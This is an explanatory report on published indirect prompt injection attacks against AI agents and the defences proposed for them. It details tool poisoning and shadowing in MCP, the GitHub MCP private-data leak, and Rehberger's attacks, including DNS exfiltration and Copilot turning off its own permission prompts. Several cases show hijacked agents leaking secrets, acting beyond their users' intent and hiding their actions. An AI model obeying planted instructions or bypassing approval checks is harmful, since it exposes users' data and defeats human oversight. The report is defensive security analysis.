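# Security researchers' published attacks on AI agents and the fixes they call for

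## How planted text can take control of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as reading files, opening web pages, searching a mailbox or sending messages. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for the agent to read them during an ordinary task. If the attack works, the agent carries out the instructions as though its user had given them. The aim is often exfiltration, which means moving private data to where the attacker can read it.

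In 2025, three groups of security practitioners published attacks of this kind on products in everyday use. Invariant Labs, a Swiss AI security company, showed that agents could leak private data through tools connected by the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, published flaws in a series of AI products throughout August under the title Month of AI Bugs. Brave, the maker of a web browser, showed that text on a web page could take control of the assistant in Comet, a rival browser made by Perplexity. All three argued that makers must build protection into the system around the model because they cannot rely on training the model to resist.

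### One stream of text

A language model takes text and produces a likely continuation. An ordinary program turns the model into an agent by giving it a list of tools and carrying out requests to use them. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, such as one to search the mailbox for a certain name, the program runs the search, adds the results to the text, and returns all of it to the model to continue. The cycle repeats until the task is finished.

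The model therefore receives everything it works from as one sequence: the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools have fetched. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools* describes how the company's software builds the tool definitions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Users do not normally see the tool descriptions, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025), so a tool's author can address the model without the user noticing.

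Developers use markers called role tags to show a model which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to treat tool output as information, never as commands. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how closely models follow these tags. They trained classifiers to identify a passage's tag from the model's internal activity, using identical passages under different tags so that the wording could give no clue. When text sounded like a user but had a tool tag, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Style is a bad way for a model to judge where text comes from, because an attacker can choose the style of a planted passage but not its tag.

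Older systems had a similar weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how the phone system ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases were open to a similar attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection in 2022, but a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C warns against taking the comparison too far in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can keep instructions and data apart in a database, but a language model only predicts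 the next piece of text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

### A worked example

Suppose an architect uses an AI assistant that can read all her mail, open web pages and send messages. She receives what looks like an enquiry from a new client. The sender has hidden instructions below the signature, in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant that processes the message to find the architect's recent correspondence about a competition bid, send a copy to a certain address, and leave all this out of its summary.

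The architect asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The program fetches the unread messages and adds them, including the white text, to the model's input. If the model treats the white text as a request, it calls for a search of the mailbox. The program runs the search and adds the bid to the input. The model then calls for a message to the attacker's address, and the program sends it. All this happens without the architect clicking on anything, and she receives a tidy summary of eleven emails.

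Besides emailing stolen text, the assistant could leak it by requesting a page or picture from the attacker's server with the text written into the web address, because the server can record every address requested from it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists two aims other than stealing data that an attacker might have against a mail and calendar assistant: sending messages in the victim's name, such as a request that a colleague approve a sensitive action, and deleting or hiding mail that the victim needs. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the term indirect prompt injection, had already described attacks on personal assistants that read and send email.

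An attacker can steal the bid only if the assistant can see private data, reads text that a stranger wrote, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft but makes the assistant less useful.

Giving the assistant a fresh account with no old mail removes the private data, so planted text can't make it leak the bid. The text can still make the assistant write to other people in the architect's name or mislead her about what the day's messages contain. She also loses most of what she wanted, since the assistant can no longer answer questions from her correspondence.

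Suppose instead that the assistant is allowed to read only what the architect and a few trusted colleagues have written. The stranger's email then never reaches the model. An attacker could still break into a colleague's account, or a colleague could forward a poisoned document in good faith. The restriction also makes the mail assistant much less useful, because it can't read email from strangers or open web pages.

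Blocking the assistant from sending data out usually sacrifices the least usefulness. The assistant could write drafts for the architect to send, and never open a web address that the model composed. She would lose automatic replies and free browsing but keep search and summaries. A planted instruction could still distort a summary, delete a message if the assistant has that power, or slip something into a draft that she then sends. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, his archive of short posts, Willison quotes the company's caution that injected text may still affect the accuracy of an answer. He also quotes its security chief's remark that the setting is "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful.

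The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *GitHub MCP Exploited* first used the phrase to describe one of Invariant's findings, and Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) made it a general rule: an agent that combines all three can be tricked into handing private data to an attacker. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that the task often fixes one of the three in advance. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read untrusted content, so whoever sets it up must take away the secrets or the network connection. The trifecta tests only for the risk of theft, so an agent with no private data but full power to delete files would pass.

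### Four kinds of repair

A *patch* is a software change that closes one route of attack. Willison lists fourteen AI products in which researchers found exfiltration flaws between April 2023 and February 2025. He says the makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A patch stops the attack only if there is no other route, which is hard to establish. Anthropic had restricted the tool its Claude assistant uses to open web pages to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that the model could not write stolen data into an address it made up. The one exception was links on pages already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used that exception. Paul built a site of nested links, one for each letter, and got the assistant to spell out its user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose.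 Anthropic then removed the exception.

A *model-side defence* trains the model to ignore injected instructions, or uses another model to detect them or to judge the agent's actions. It works only if the model recognises a planted instruction however the attacker words it, including wording designed to defeat that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the 12 reported attack success rates near zero. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

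Newer models are nonetheless much harder to fool. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an assistant by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against obeying emails, a set-up close to the architect's. The result is impressive, but it covers only the attacks that people happened to try. Sellers of detection products often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends fifty emails has a 92% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

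An *architectural defence* is a limit that ordinary software enforces outside the model, and that holds even if the model is fooled. One common form is a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Another is least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task needs. David C recommends a version that Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion, in which an agent processing someone's text keeps only the powers one would give that person.

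Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that would suit the architect's assistant. In one, the model writes a fixed plan before it reads any mail. A plan to fetch and summarise messages has no step for sending one, and the white text cannot add it. The protection is weaker when she asks for a reply to the stranger's enquiry, because the plan then includes sending. Planted text could influence what the reply contains, and could even cause data to be hidden in it as invisible characters. In another design, a second model with no tools reads the untrusted mail and passes on its results in a form that keeps the model with the tools from reading them. An attacker could still tamper with a draft under this design.

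Such defences also depend on someone setting the limits correctly. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could by default contact only the domains on an allowlist, a list of destinations that need no approval. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor noticed that Anthropic's own domain was on the list and, as Willison recounts, made the agent upload a user's files there, into an account the attacker controlled. The software allowed the upload because it enforced the list as written.

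A *permission prompt* asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. This works only if the prompt accurately shows what the agent will do, and the user reads it, understands it and is willing to refuse. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software developers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, according to Willison's account of the results. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was promoting an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks each action. By Anthropic's figures, auto mode would have stopped 89% of the same commands. The low figure for people is still plausible, because someone who has approved thirty harmless requests in a row will probably approve the next one.

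### From private report to public record

Researchers who find such flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maker, allow time for a fix (often 90 days) and then publish. Publication lets users judge their own risk and pressures reluctant makers to fix the flaw.

Many published flaws receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that identifies each flaw by year and serial number. Severity scores usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and treats 9 or more as critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much the attack could harm the secrecy, integrity or availability of data. A flaw can score high without ever having been used in an attack. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711),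 a flaw through which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without any action by the recipient.

The disclosure procedure was developed for flaws that a maker can find in its code and remove, so it does not suit prompt injection well. Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft that hidden instructions in a Word document could make the Copilot assistant copy them into other documents. Microsoft had 144 days before publication, but Willison found no measure in place by then that covered the whole class of attack. Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in its Antigravity coding tool, so new reports of it earned no reward.

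Most of the public evidence comes from demonstrations, in which researchers attack their own accounts and machines to prove that an attack is possible. These demonstrations are frequent: Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. They do not show how often criminals use such attacks or how much criminals gain from them.

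The attacks that Invariant Labs, Rehberger and Brave published in 2025 were all demonstrations, but injection has also been used outside research. Adnan Khan warned the makers of Cline, a coding agent, that text in the title of a public bug report could hijack the agent that sorted their incoming reports, and from there expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. They did not deal with the warning promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version. It installed another AI agent on users' machines and, by Willison's account, did nothing worse. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud company had also used injection, as a measure against abuse,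 and said in December that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions.

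## Invariant Labs on poisoned tool descriptions and the GitHub leak

Invariant Labs published two attacks on MCP in the spring of 2025. In April its researchers took control of an agent by writing instructions into a tool's description. In May they made an agent leak private data through tools that all worked as intended, and they based their main argument about defences on that case.

### Instructions in a tool's description

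An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the client is the application that connects to it on the user's behalf. When a client connects, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the MCP standard does not limit the description's length or content. Most clients join the descriptions from all connected servers into one prompt, according to a personal post by Beurer-Kellner, Invariant's chief technology officer. A tool's description can therefore influence the model even if the agent never uses the tool.

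Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description. In the first experiment, the researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a server whose tool added two numbers. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to first read two files on the user's computer and put the contents in an extra input field. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other services, and the other held an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to remote machines. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and passed their contents to the tool, and so to whoever ran the server. It also followed an instruction to hide this behind an explanation of arithmetic.

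Cursor asked for permission before running the tool, but its approval window showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view hid the SSH key. A careful user would have seen a request to add two numbers and had no reason to refuse.

For the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. In the adding tool's description, they claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent the user's email there, although the user had named a different recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. The agent didn't need to run the malicious tool, so a log of its tool calls could show only the trusted one.

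Users can be attacked even if they avoid suspicious tools. Beurer-Kellner describes the rug pull, in which someone publishes a useful tool, waits until people have approved it, and then changes the description. The client fetches the new text from the server, and the user may never see it.

Invariant asked client makers to show users the full tool descriptions and to pin them. To pin a description, the client stores a fingerprint of the approved text and rejects any later version that doesn't match. This stops rug pulls, in which a server changes a description after approval, but not a description that was malicious when the user approved it. Invariant also wanted stricter limits on the data that can pass between servers, the only one of these measures that would still protect a user who had approved a poisoned tool.

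### From a public issue to a public pull request

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change repositories using the access its user has granted.

In Invariant's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner (2025) described a demonstration on an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. As the attacker, they opened an issue on the game in which they praised its author and requested that more information about the author, gathered from all the author's repositories, be added to the project's public introduction. As the user, they then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue,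 opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone could read. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, so the attack worked only if the user had turned this off or approved the calls without checking them. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* described such behavior as somewhat reckless but probably not far-fetched.

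Nobody had tampered with any of the tools. One returned an issue, another returned files the user was entitled to read, and a third opened a pull request. Invariant calls this a toxic agent flow, in which planted text leads an agent to combine legitimate tools in a harmful way. The requests that reach GitHub's server carry valid credentials and don't show whether the user or the issue prompted them. Some users do want to read a private repository and then write to a public one. Invariant therefore said that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by changing its server, and that the agent system had to provide the protection.

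### Why Invariant did not rely on the model

Invariant argued against relying on model alignment for two reasons. First, Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model with extensive safety training, had followed a fairly simple injection that many off-the-shelf detectors also missed. Second, general training cannot anticipate the security needs of every user and organisation. A model may recognise most attacks and still not know which of a company's projects are confidential, or who is allowed to know about them. Invariant wanted system-level measures to complement the model's own safeguards.

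The first part rests on one demonstration with one model, and Invariant gave no success rate. Later tests provide a better measure, at least for tool poisoning. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises MCPTox, an earlier benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, reported more mixed results in July 2026. They ran 45 poisoning scenarios on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks and one set-up with no framework. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%. Claude Fable 5 followed the attacker in 0.4% of valid tests, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon's Nova Pro in 49.7%. Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed about twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

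These rates mostly measure how often models obeyed the malicious instructions. Only 12.1% of the successful attacks verifiably delivered the secret to the attacker's server, partly because many of the test's malicious tools recorded a request without sending anything. The scenarios also came from published techniques, so some models may have trained on similar ones. A low score is weak evidence that a model would resist an adaptive attack. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

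None of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions for attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control a server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. That is reasonable if users vet their servers, but a rug pull happens afterwards. The maintainers of MCP's development kit said the client's review of tool calls was the protection against rug pulls. Such a review might reveal little, as Cursor's approval window had shown.

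The first part of Invariant's argument is therefore weaker for the best 2026 models than it was for Claude 4 Opus, but the second part does not depend on how often a model is fooled.

### One repository per session

Invariant illustrated its approach with a rule for Guardrails, its product for checking an agent's tool calls. The rule stops the agent if it calls GitHub's repository tools on two different repositories in one session. In the demonstration, the agent had already read an issue from the game's repository, so its first attempt to open a private one would have broken the rule, however the issue was worded.

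The rule does not stop leaks within a repository. According to GitHub's label documentation on pkg.go.dev, even a public repository has private parts, such as draft releases, security alerts and unpublished security advisories. An agent with access to an unpublished advisory could copy it into a public comment in the same repository. The rule also covers only the tools on its list. If the agent can read the user's mailbox through another server, planted text could make it post an email in the one repository it is allowed to use. Planted text could also make the agent propose harmful code there.

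The rule blocks some ordinary work. A developer could not have the agent move a customer's report from a public repository to a private one, or copy a finished fix the other way. The agent also could not compare two public repositories, although that puts no private data at risk. Updating the same library in five repositories would take five sessions. Invariant wrote that the rule preserved full functionality "within authorized boundaries", but all of these tasks fall outside those boundaries.

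Invariant had a commercial interest in this advice. The same post recommended Guardrails and the company's scanner, MCP-scan, and invited readers to join an early access programme. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called such tools "not a complete fix either". Invariant's interest is a reason to doubt that users need a specialised product, but the attack works regardless, and other software could enforce the same rule.

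One alternative is a narrower access token, which limits what the agent can reach on GitHub. Formal's *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks* argues that a token restricted to public repositories keeps an injected agent away from private data. Such a token would have prevented the leak in the demonstration, and GitHub would have enforced the restriction whatever the model did. Invariant also recommended least privilege, but objected that tokens impose rigid limits. A developer who works on public and private code needs a separate token for each and has to remember to switch, since a single token that covers both would expose the private code again. Narrow tokens work well for an agent with one fixed job but are less convenient for a general assistant.

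### What GitHub and MCP changed

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets and blocking those that contained any unless the user chose to proceed. The scan looks for tokens, keys and credentials, many of which have a recognisable format. Personal details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad have no such format, so the scan would not have blocked Invariant's pull request. GitHub warned that the feature would not stop leaks of data other than secrets.

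GitHub (2025) described two further changes made in December. The server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. Users can also turn on a lockdown mode, which withholds content in public repositories written by anyone without push access, meaning permission to change the code directly. Removing hidden text would not have stopped Invariant's attack, because the malicious issue was in plain view. Lockdown mode would have stopped it, because the agent would have received an error instead of the text. GitHub could therefore block this particular attack through changes to its own server, contrary to the broadest reading of Invariant's claim. However, lockdown mode also prevents the agent from reading bug reports from outsiders, which is a large part of why someone would have it look at a public project's issues.

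In January 2026, GitHub started hiding tools that a user's older-style token did not permit (GitHub, 2026). This reduces clutter and errors, but it doesn't stop an agent with access to two repositories from carrying data between them.

MCP itself changed less on this point. A server can attach annotations to a tool, for example to mark it as read-only, but Model Context Protocol (2026) tells clients not to trust these annotations unless they trust the server. In April 2026, *MCPThreatHive* (2026) noted that the standard still had no version pinning for tool descriptions. The headline changes in the July specification, listed in Model Context Protocol's *4 posts tagged protocol*, include stronger authorisation but not pinning. Authorisation controls who may use a server, but a poisoned description can come from a server the user has properly authorised.

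### Separating the plan from the data

A more general defence would let an agent work across repositories without letting planted text direct it. In their June 2025 paper on design patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out a principle for this: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper is not independent support for Invariant's position, because Beurer-Kellner and co-author Marc Fischer also wrote Invariant's April notice. Most of its authors, however, worked elsewhere, at institutions including ETH Zurich, Google and IBM.

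The paper's six patterns all restrict what an agent can do. In the simplest, the model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results. In another, a separate model reads each document and may return only a constrained answer, such as yes or no. An agent could use this second pattern to sort GitHub issues into bugs and requests, and a malicious issue could at most cause its own misclassification. But the agent could not fix a bug this way, because it would receive only the issue's category, not a description of the problem.

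CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, permits more complex tasks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The system handles the request as follows:

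1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the two details, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes under a variable name, so the planning model never reads them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name.
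4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the notes, it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the recipient against a security policy. It can send the document to a known address and ask the user about an unknown one.

The last two steps fix a weakness in Willison's earlier design, which also used two models. In that design, an attacker who could alter the notes could redirect the planned email to the wrong person by replacing Bob's address, without changing the plan.

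A CaMeL agent asked to summarise the open issues on GitHub would plan its steps before reading them, so the planted issue could not make it open private repositories. A request to fix whatever the issues describe is harder, because the agent has to read an issue before it knows which files to open, while CaMeL requires the possible steps in advance. Someone must also write and maintain the security policies, and too many requests for approval would tire users, as CaMeL's creators acknowledged.

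*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models, in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

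They tested security on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted attacks. Without CaMeL and with no attack present, the models completed an average of 71.0% of tasks in the original benchmark and 71.7% in the multi-agent version. CaMeL reduced completion substantially on the multi-agent version too, again with smaller losses for the two strongest models. It cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without protection. For a developer using GPT-5.5, CaMeL would therefore reduce task completion without measurably improving security against fixed attacks like these. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model would be to defend against adaptive attacks, which the benchmark does not include.

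The remaining attacks succeeded because of the way agents passed work to one another. In a separate demonstration, one agent fetched data about job applicants that included a planted instruction. The coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. No attack then succeeded on the benchmark, but the change lowered completion of the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. They ran all these tests without CaMeL's optional security policies, so the figures exclude any further effect of blocked actions or requests for approval.

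### Following the data

Information-flow control, which CaMeL uses in its last two steps, can also work without a fixed plan. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains a version built with GitHub, using Invariant's attack as an example. Software labels everything the agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. When the agent reads an outsider's issue, its session becomes untrusted. If the agent then opens a private repository, the session also becomes private, and the software blocks the agent from posting publicly, which would complete the lethal trifecta.

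This is less restrictive than Invariant's rule. The agent can compare two public repositories, or use a public issue while working in a private one. It still can't move a finished fix from a private repository to a public one after reading an outsider's issue, unless a person approves.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, puts similar checks in a gateway between the client and its servers. In the GitHub example, the gateway blocks the agent when it tries to open a private repository after reading the public issue. This is stricter than Microsoft's version, which blocks the agent only when it tries to publish. Someone has to write the gateway's tool labels by hand. The system also distinguishes only high from low confidentiality, and a tool that reads both public and private repositories needs special treatment.

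Labels can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, an agent is answering its user's email. One colleague has sent the user a preview of the quarterly sales, and another, who is not yet allowed to see the figures, has asked about them. A helpful agent might answer the question, but the software blocks an automatic reply because the second colleague was not a recipient of the preview. Invariant said general training could not anticipate local rules of this kind.

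Microsoft describes the system as a prototype. Users must turn on the labels in GitHub's server, and enforcement in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and covers only some tools. GitHub labels files in private repositories as trusted because it assumes only collaborators can change them. If a collaborator copies in a document from outside, any instructions planted in it will also be labeled as trusted.

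## Johann Rehberger and the Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, attacked agents themselves, mostly ones that write software, rather than the connections between agents and their tools that Invariant had attacked. He tested enough agents to show how often the same few faults recurred. He has set up several offensive security teams, which attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. Willison's posts about him cover earlier injection flaws in products from Google, GitHub, Anthropic and xAI.

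Rehberger published 29 posts in August 2025. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) describes the project's aims as raising awareness of security flaws in agents and putting pressure on makers who did not respond to private reports.

### Which products failed, and how

Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists twelve posts that mainly concern data leaks and eight that concern running an attacker's code or taking remote control of the agent's machine. Four deal with instructions hidden in Unicode characters that people cannot see on screen but some models can read. Two show agents opening a private machine to the internet. The others cover a file-access flaw in an Anthropic MCP server, missing approval checks in the code editor Windsurf, and a demonstration virus called AgentHopper.

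Rehberger's posts and his December talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), give these responses from makers:

| Product and maker | What the posts showed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Data leak | Fixed in 11 days |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | Code execution | Fixed in about six weeks |
| Amazon Q Developer (Amazon) | Data leak, code execution, hidden instructions | Fixed the leak and the code execution, the latter in 12 days |
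| Kiro (Amazon) | Code execution | Fixed |
| Amp | Code execution, data leak, hidden instructions | Fixed all three |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Leak of chat history and memories | Fixed by December 2025 |
| Jules (Google) | Data leak, remote control, hidden instructions | Hidden instructions still unaddressed in December 2025 |
| OpenHands (All Hands AI) | Data leak, code execution | No fix in nearly five months; replied on the day of publication |
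| Devin (Cognition) | Code execution, data leak, files exposed to the internet | Acknowledged the report, then left questions about fixes unanswered for 120 days |
| Windsurf | Data leak, hidden instructions, missing approval checks | Flaws reported in May 2025 reappeared in a related Google product in November |

Other researchers had similar trouble with Windsurf. Tenable (2025) reported a leak in July and learned in August that it was in a queue of bugs to fix. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes another leak, which HiddenLayer reported on 1 August and published on 17 October after getting no response. Google meanwhile paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's code and built its Antigravity editor on it. In Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger found that the editor had inherited flaws he had reported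 to Windsurf six months earlier.

Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, suggested that makers had mostly left flaws open where a fix would make the product much less useful. That explanation fits agents built to browse and run commands freely, but not OpenHands, where one of the leaks was through images in the chat window. Rehberger's remedy, described in Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, was to stop loading images from untrusted sites, which would make OpenHands only slightly less useful to a programmer.

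Devin, made by Cognition, is an agent that works on programming tasks with little supervision. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access and planted instructions on a website that Devin would visit while investigating a bug report. Devin downloaded and ran his malware, which gave him control of its machine and any credentials stored there. In Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, he says he had asked Cognition to block outgoing connections by default and to have users approve sensitive actions outside the chat, where the model could not influence the approval. Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* notes that Cognition had apparently turned off automatic link previews in Slack, which closed one route for leaks. It is unclear whether Cognition later closed the others. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks* still lists missing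 approval steps and open network access among Devin's documented defaults, but the rating is undated and relies partly on earlier research.

Rehberger calls the pattern behind many of these attacks the AI Kill Chain. Planted text reaches the agent, which then uses its user's authority on the attacker's behalf and calls a tool without anyone's approval. Unlike the lethal trifecta, the pattern also covers attacks that don't steal data.

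Embrace the Red's *AgentHopper* shows how such damage could spread from one code repository to others. Text planted in a repository hijacked whichever of four agents read it, using a different flaw for each. The hijacked agent then ran a program that copied the text into the developer's other repositories, where a colleague's agent might read it next. Rehberger made the program ask for approval before each copy, and the agents' makers had fixed all four flaws by the time he published.

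Later work suggests that the products Rehberger attacked were not unusually weak. A six-month investigation found more than thirty flaws in AI coding tools, and its attacks worked on every tool tested, according to OODA Loop's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an ‘IDEsaster’*. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports on two tests of proprietary agents in 2025 and concludes that many of the weaknesses were of types long known in older software.

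### Two ways around a permission prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user before running most terminal commands, but it ran an allowlist of seemingly harmless ones without asking. Rehberger asked Claude whether any commands on the list could be misused. Four could send data out. They look up or contact internet addresses by name, and a domain's owner can run the server that answers lookups for that domain. If an agent looks up a name containing a secret, the owner receives the secret.

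In his demonstration, Rehberger planted instructions in a source code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it took a credential from another file in the project and sent it out as part of an address, without showing the developer a permission prompt. Claude had refused his first, more direct attempts, and it sometimes refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use. It complied once he disguised the purpose and chose an unfamiliar domain.

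He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed taking the four commands off the allowlist so that a person would have to approve them. Embrace the Red's *Claude Code* dates the fix to 6 June. The flaw, CVE-2025-55284, has a severity score of 7.1, and OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) attributes it to an "overly broad allowlist". A 2026 advisory in HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* describes the same mistake in Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, which approved 31 commands automatically without checking which files they would open.

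GitHub Copilot, working inside the code editor VS Code, could change the settings that governed its own permissions. It could write files in the user's project without approval, and one of those files could hold a setting that turned off every permission prompt. Rehberger planted text that made Copilot change this setting, after which it could run any command on the developer's machine. An attacker could then install malware or take whatever the developer had access to.

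Rehberger reported this flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June, and Microsoft fixed it in its August security update. Two other researchers had also found it. He again recommended human approval, writing in Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot* that ideally an agent could not modify files until a person had approved the change. Kiro and Amp had the same weakness. Makers began preventing agents from editing their own settings, but in September Rehberger showed that two agents working in one project could still edit each other's settings.

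Both products already relied on permission prompts, but attackers could bypass them in both. Requiring approval prevents the bypass, although it helps only if the person who sees the prompt refuses. Rehberger did not consider approval sufficient for agents that work unattended. For OpenHands, he also recommended a sandbox and limits on network access. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper on the whole project, lists poor isolation, reliance on model output, and missing human oversight as design failures.

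### The normalization of deviance

In December 2025 Rehberger made a broader argument in an essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He took the phrase from Diane Vaughan, who used it for organisations that relax their safety rules, suffer no consequences, and come to see the relaxed rules as normal. The pattern is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Rehberger argues that a model's output is untrusted, because models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker can influence what they read. Makers still let that output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they reduce human oversight further. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger says such organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

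A lack of reported security problems is stronger evidence that a system is secure when more capable people have tried to break it. For most agents in 2025, few had tried, and a single researcher found serious flaws in more than a dozen products within a few months. A record of failed attacks is better evidence, but only about the kinds of attack that people tried.

Few attacks have been confirmed outside research, but some of them used injection. The tampered release of Cline followed a warning about that same route, and Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public code repositories.

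### People and classifiers as reviewers

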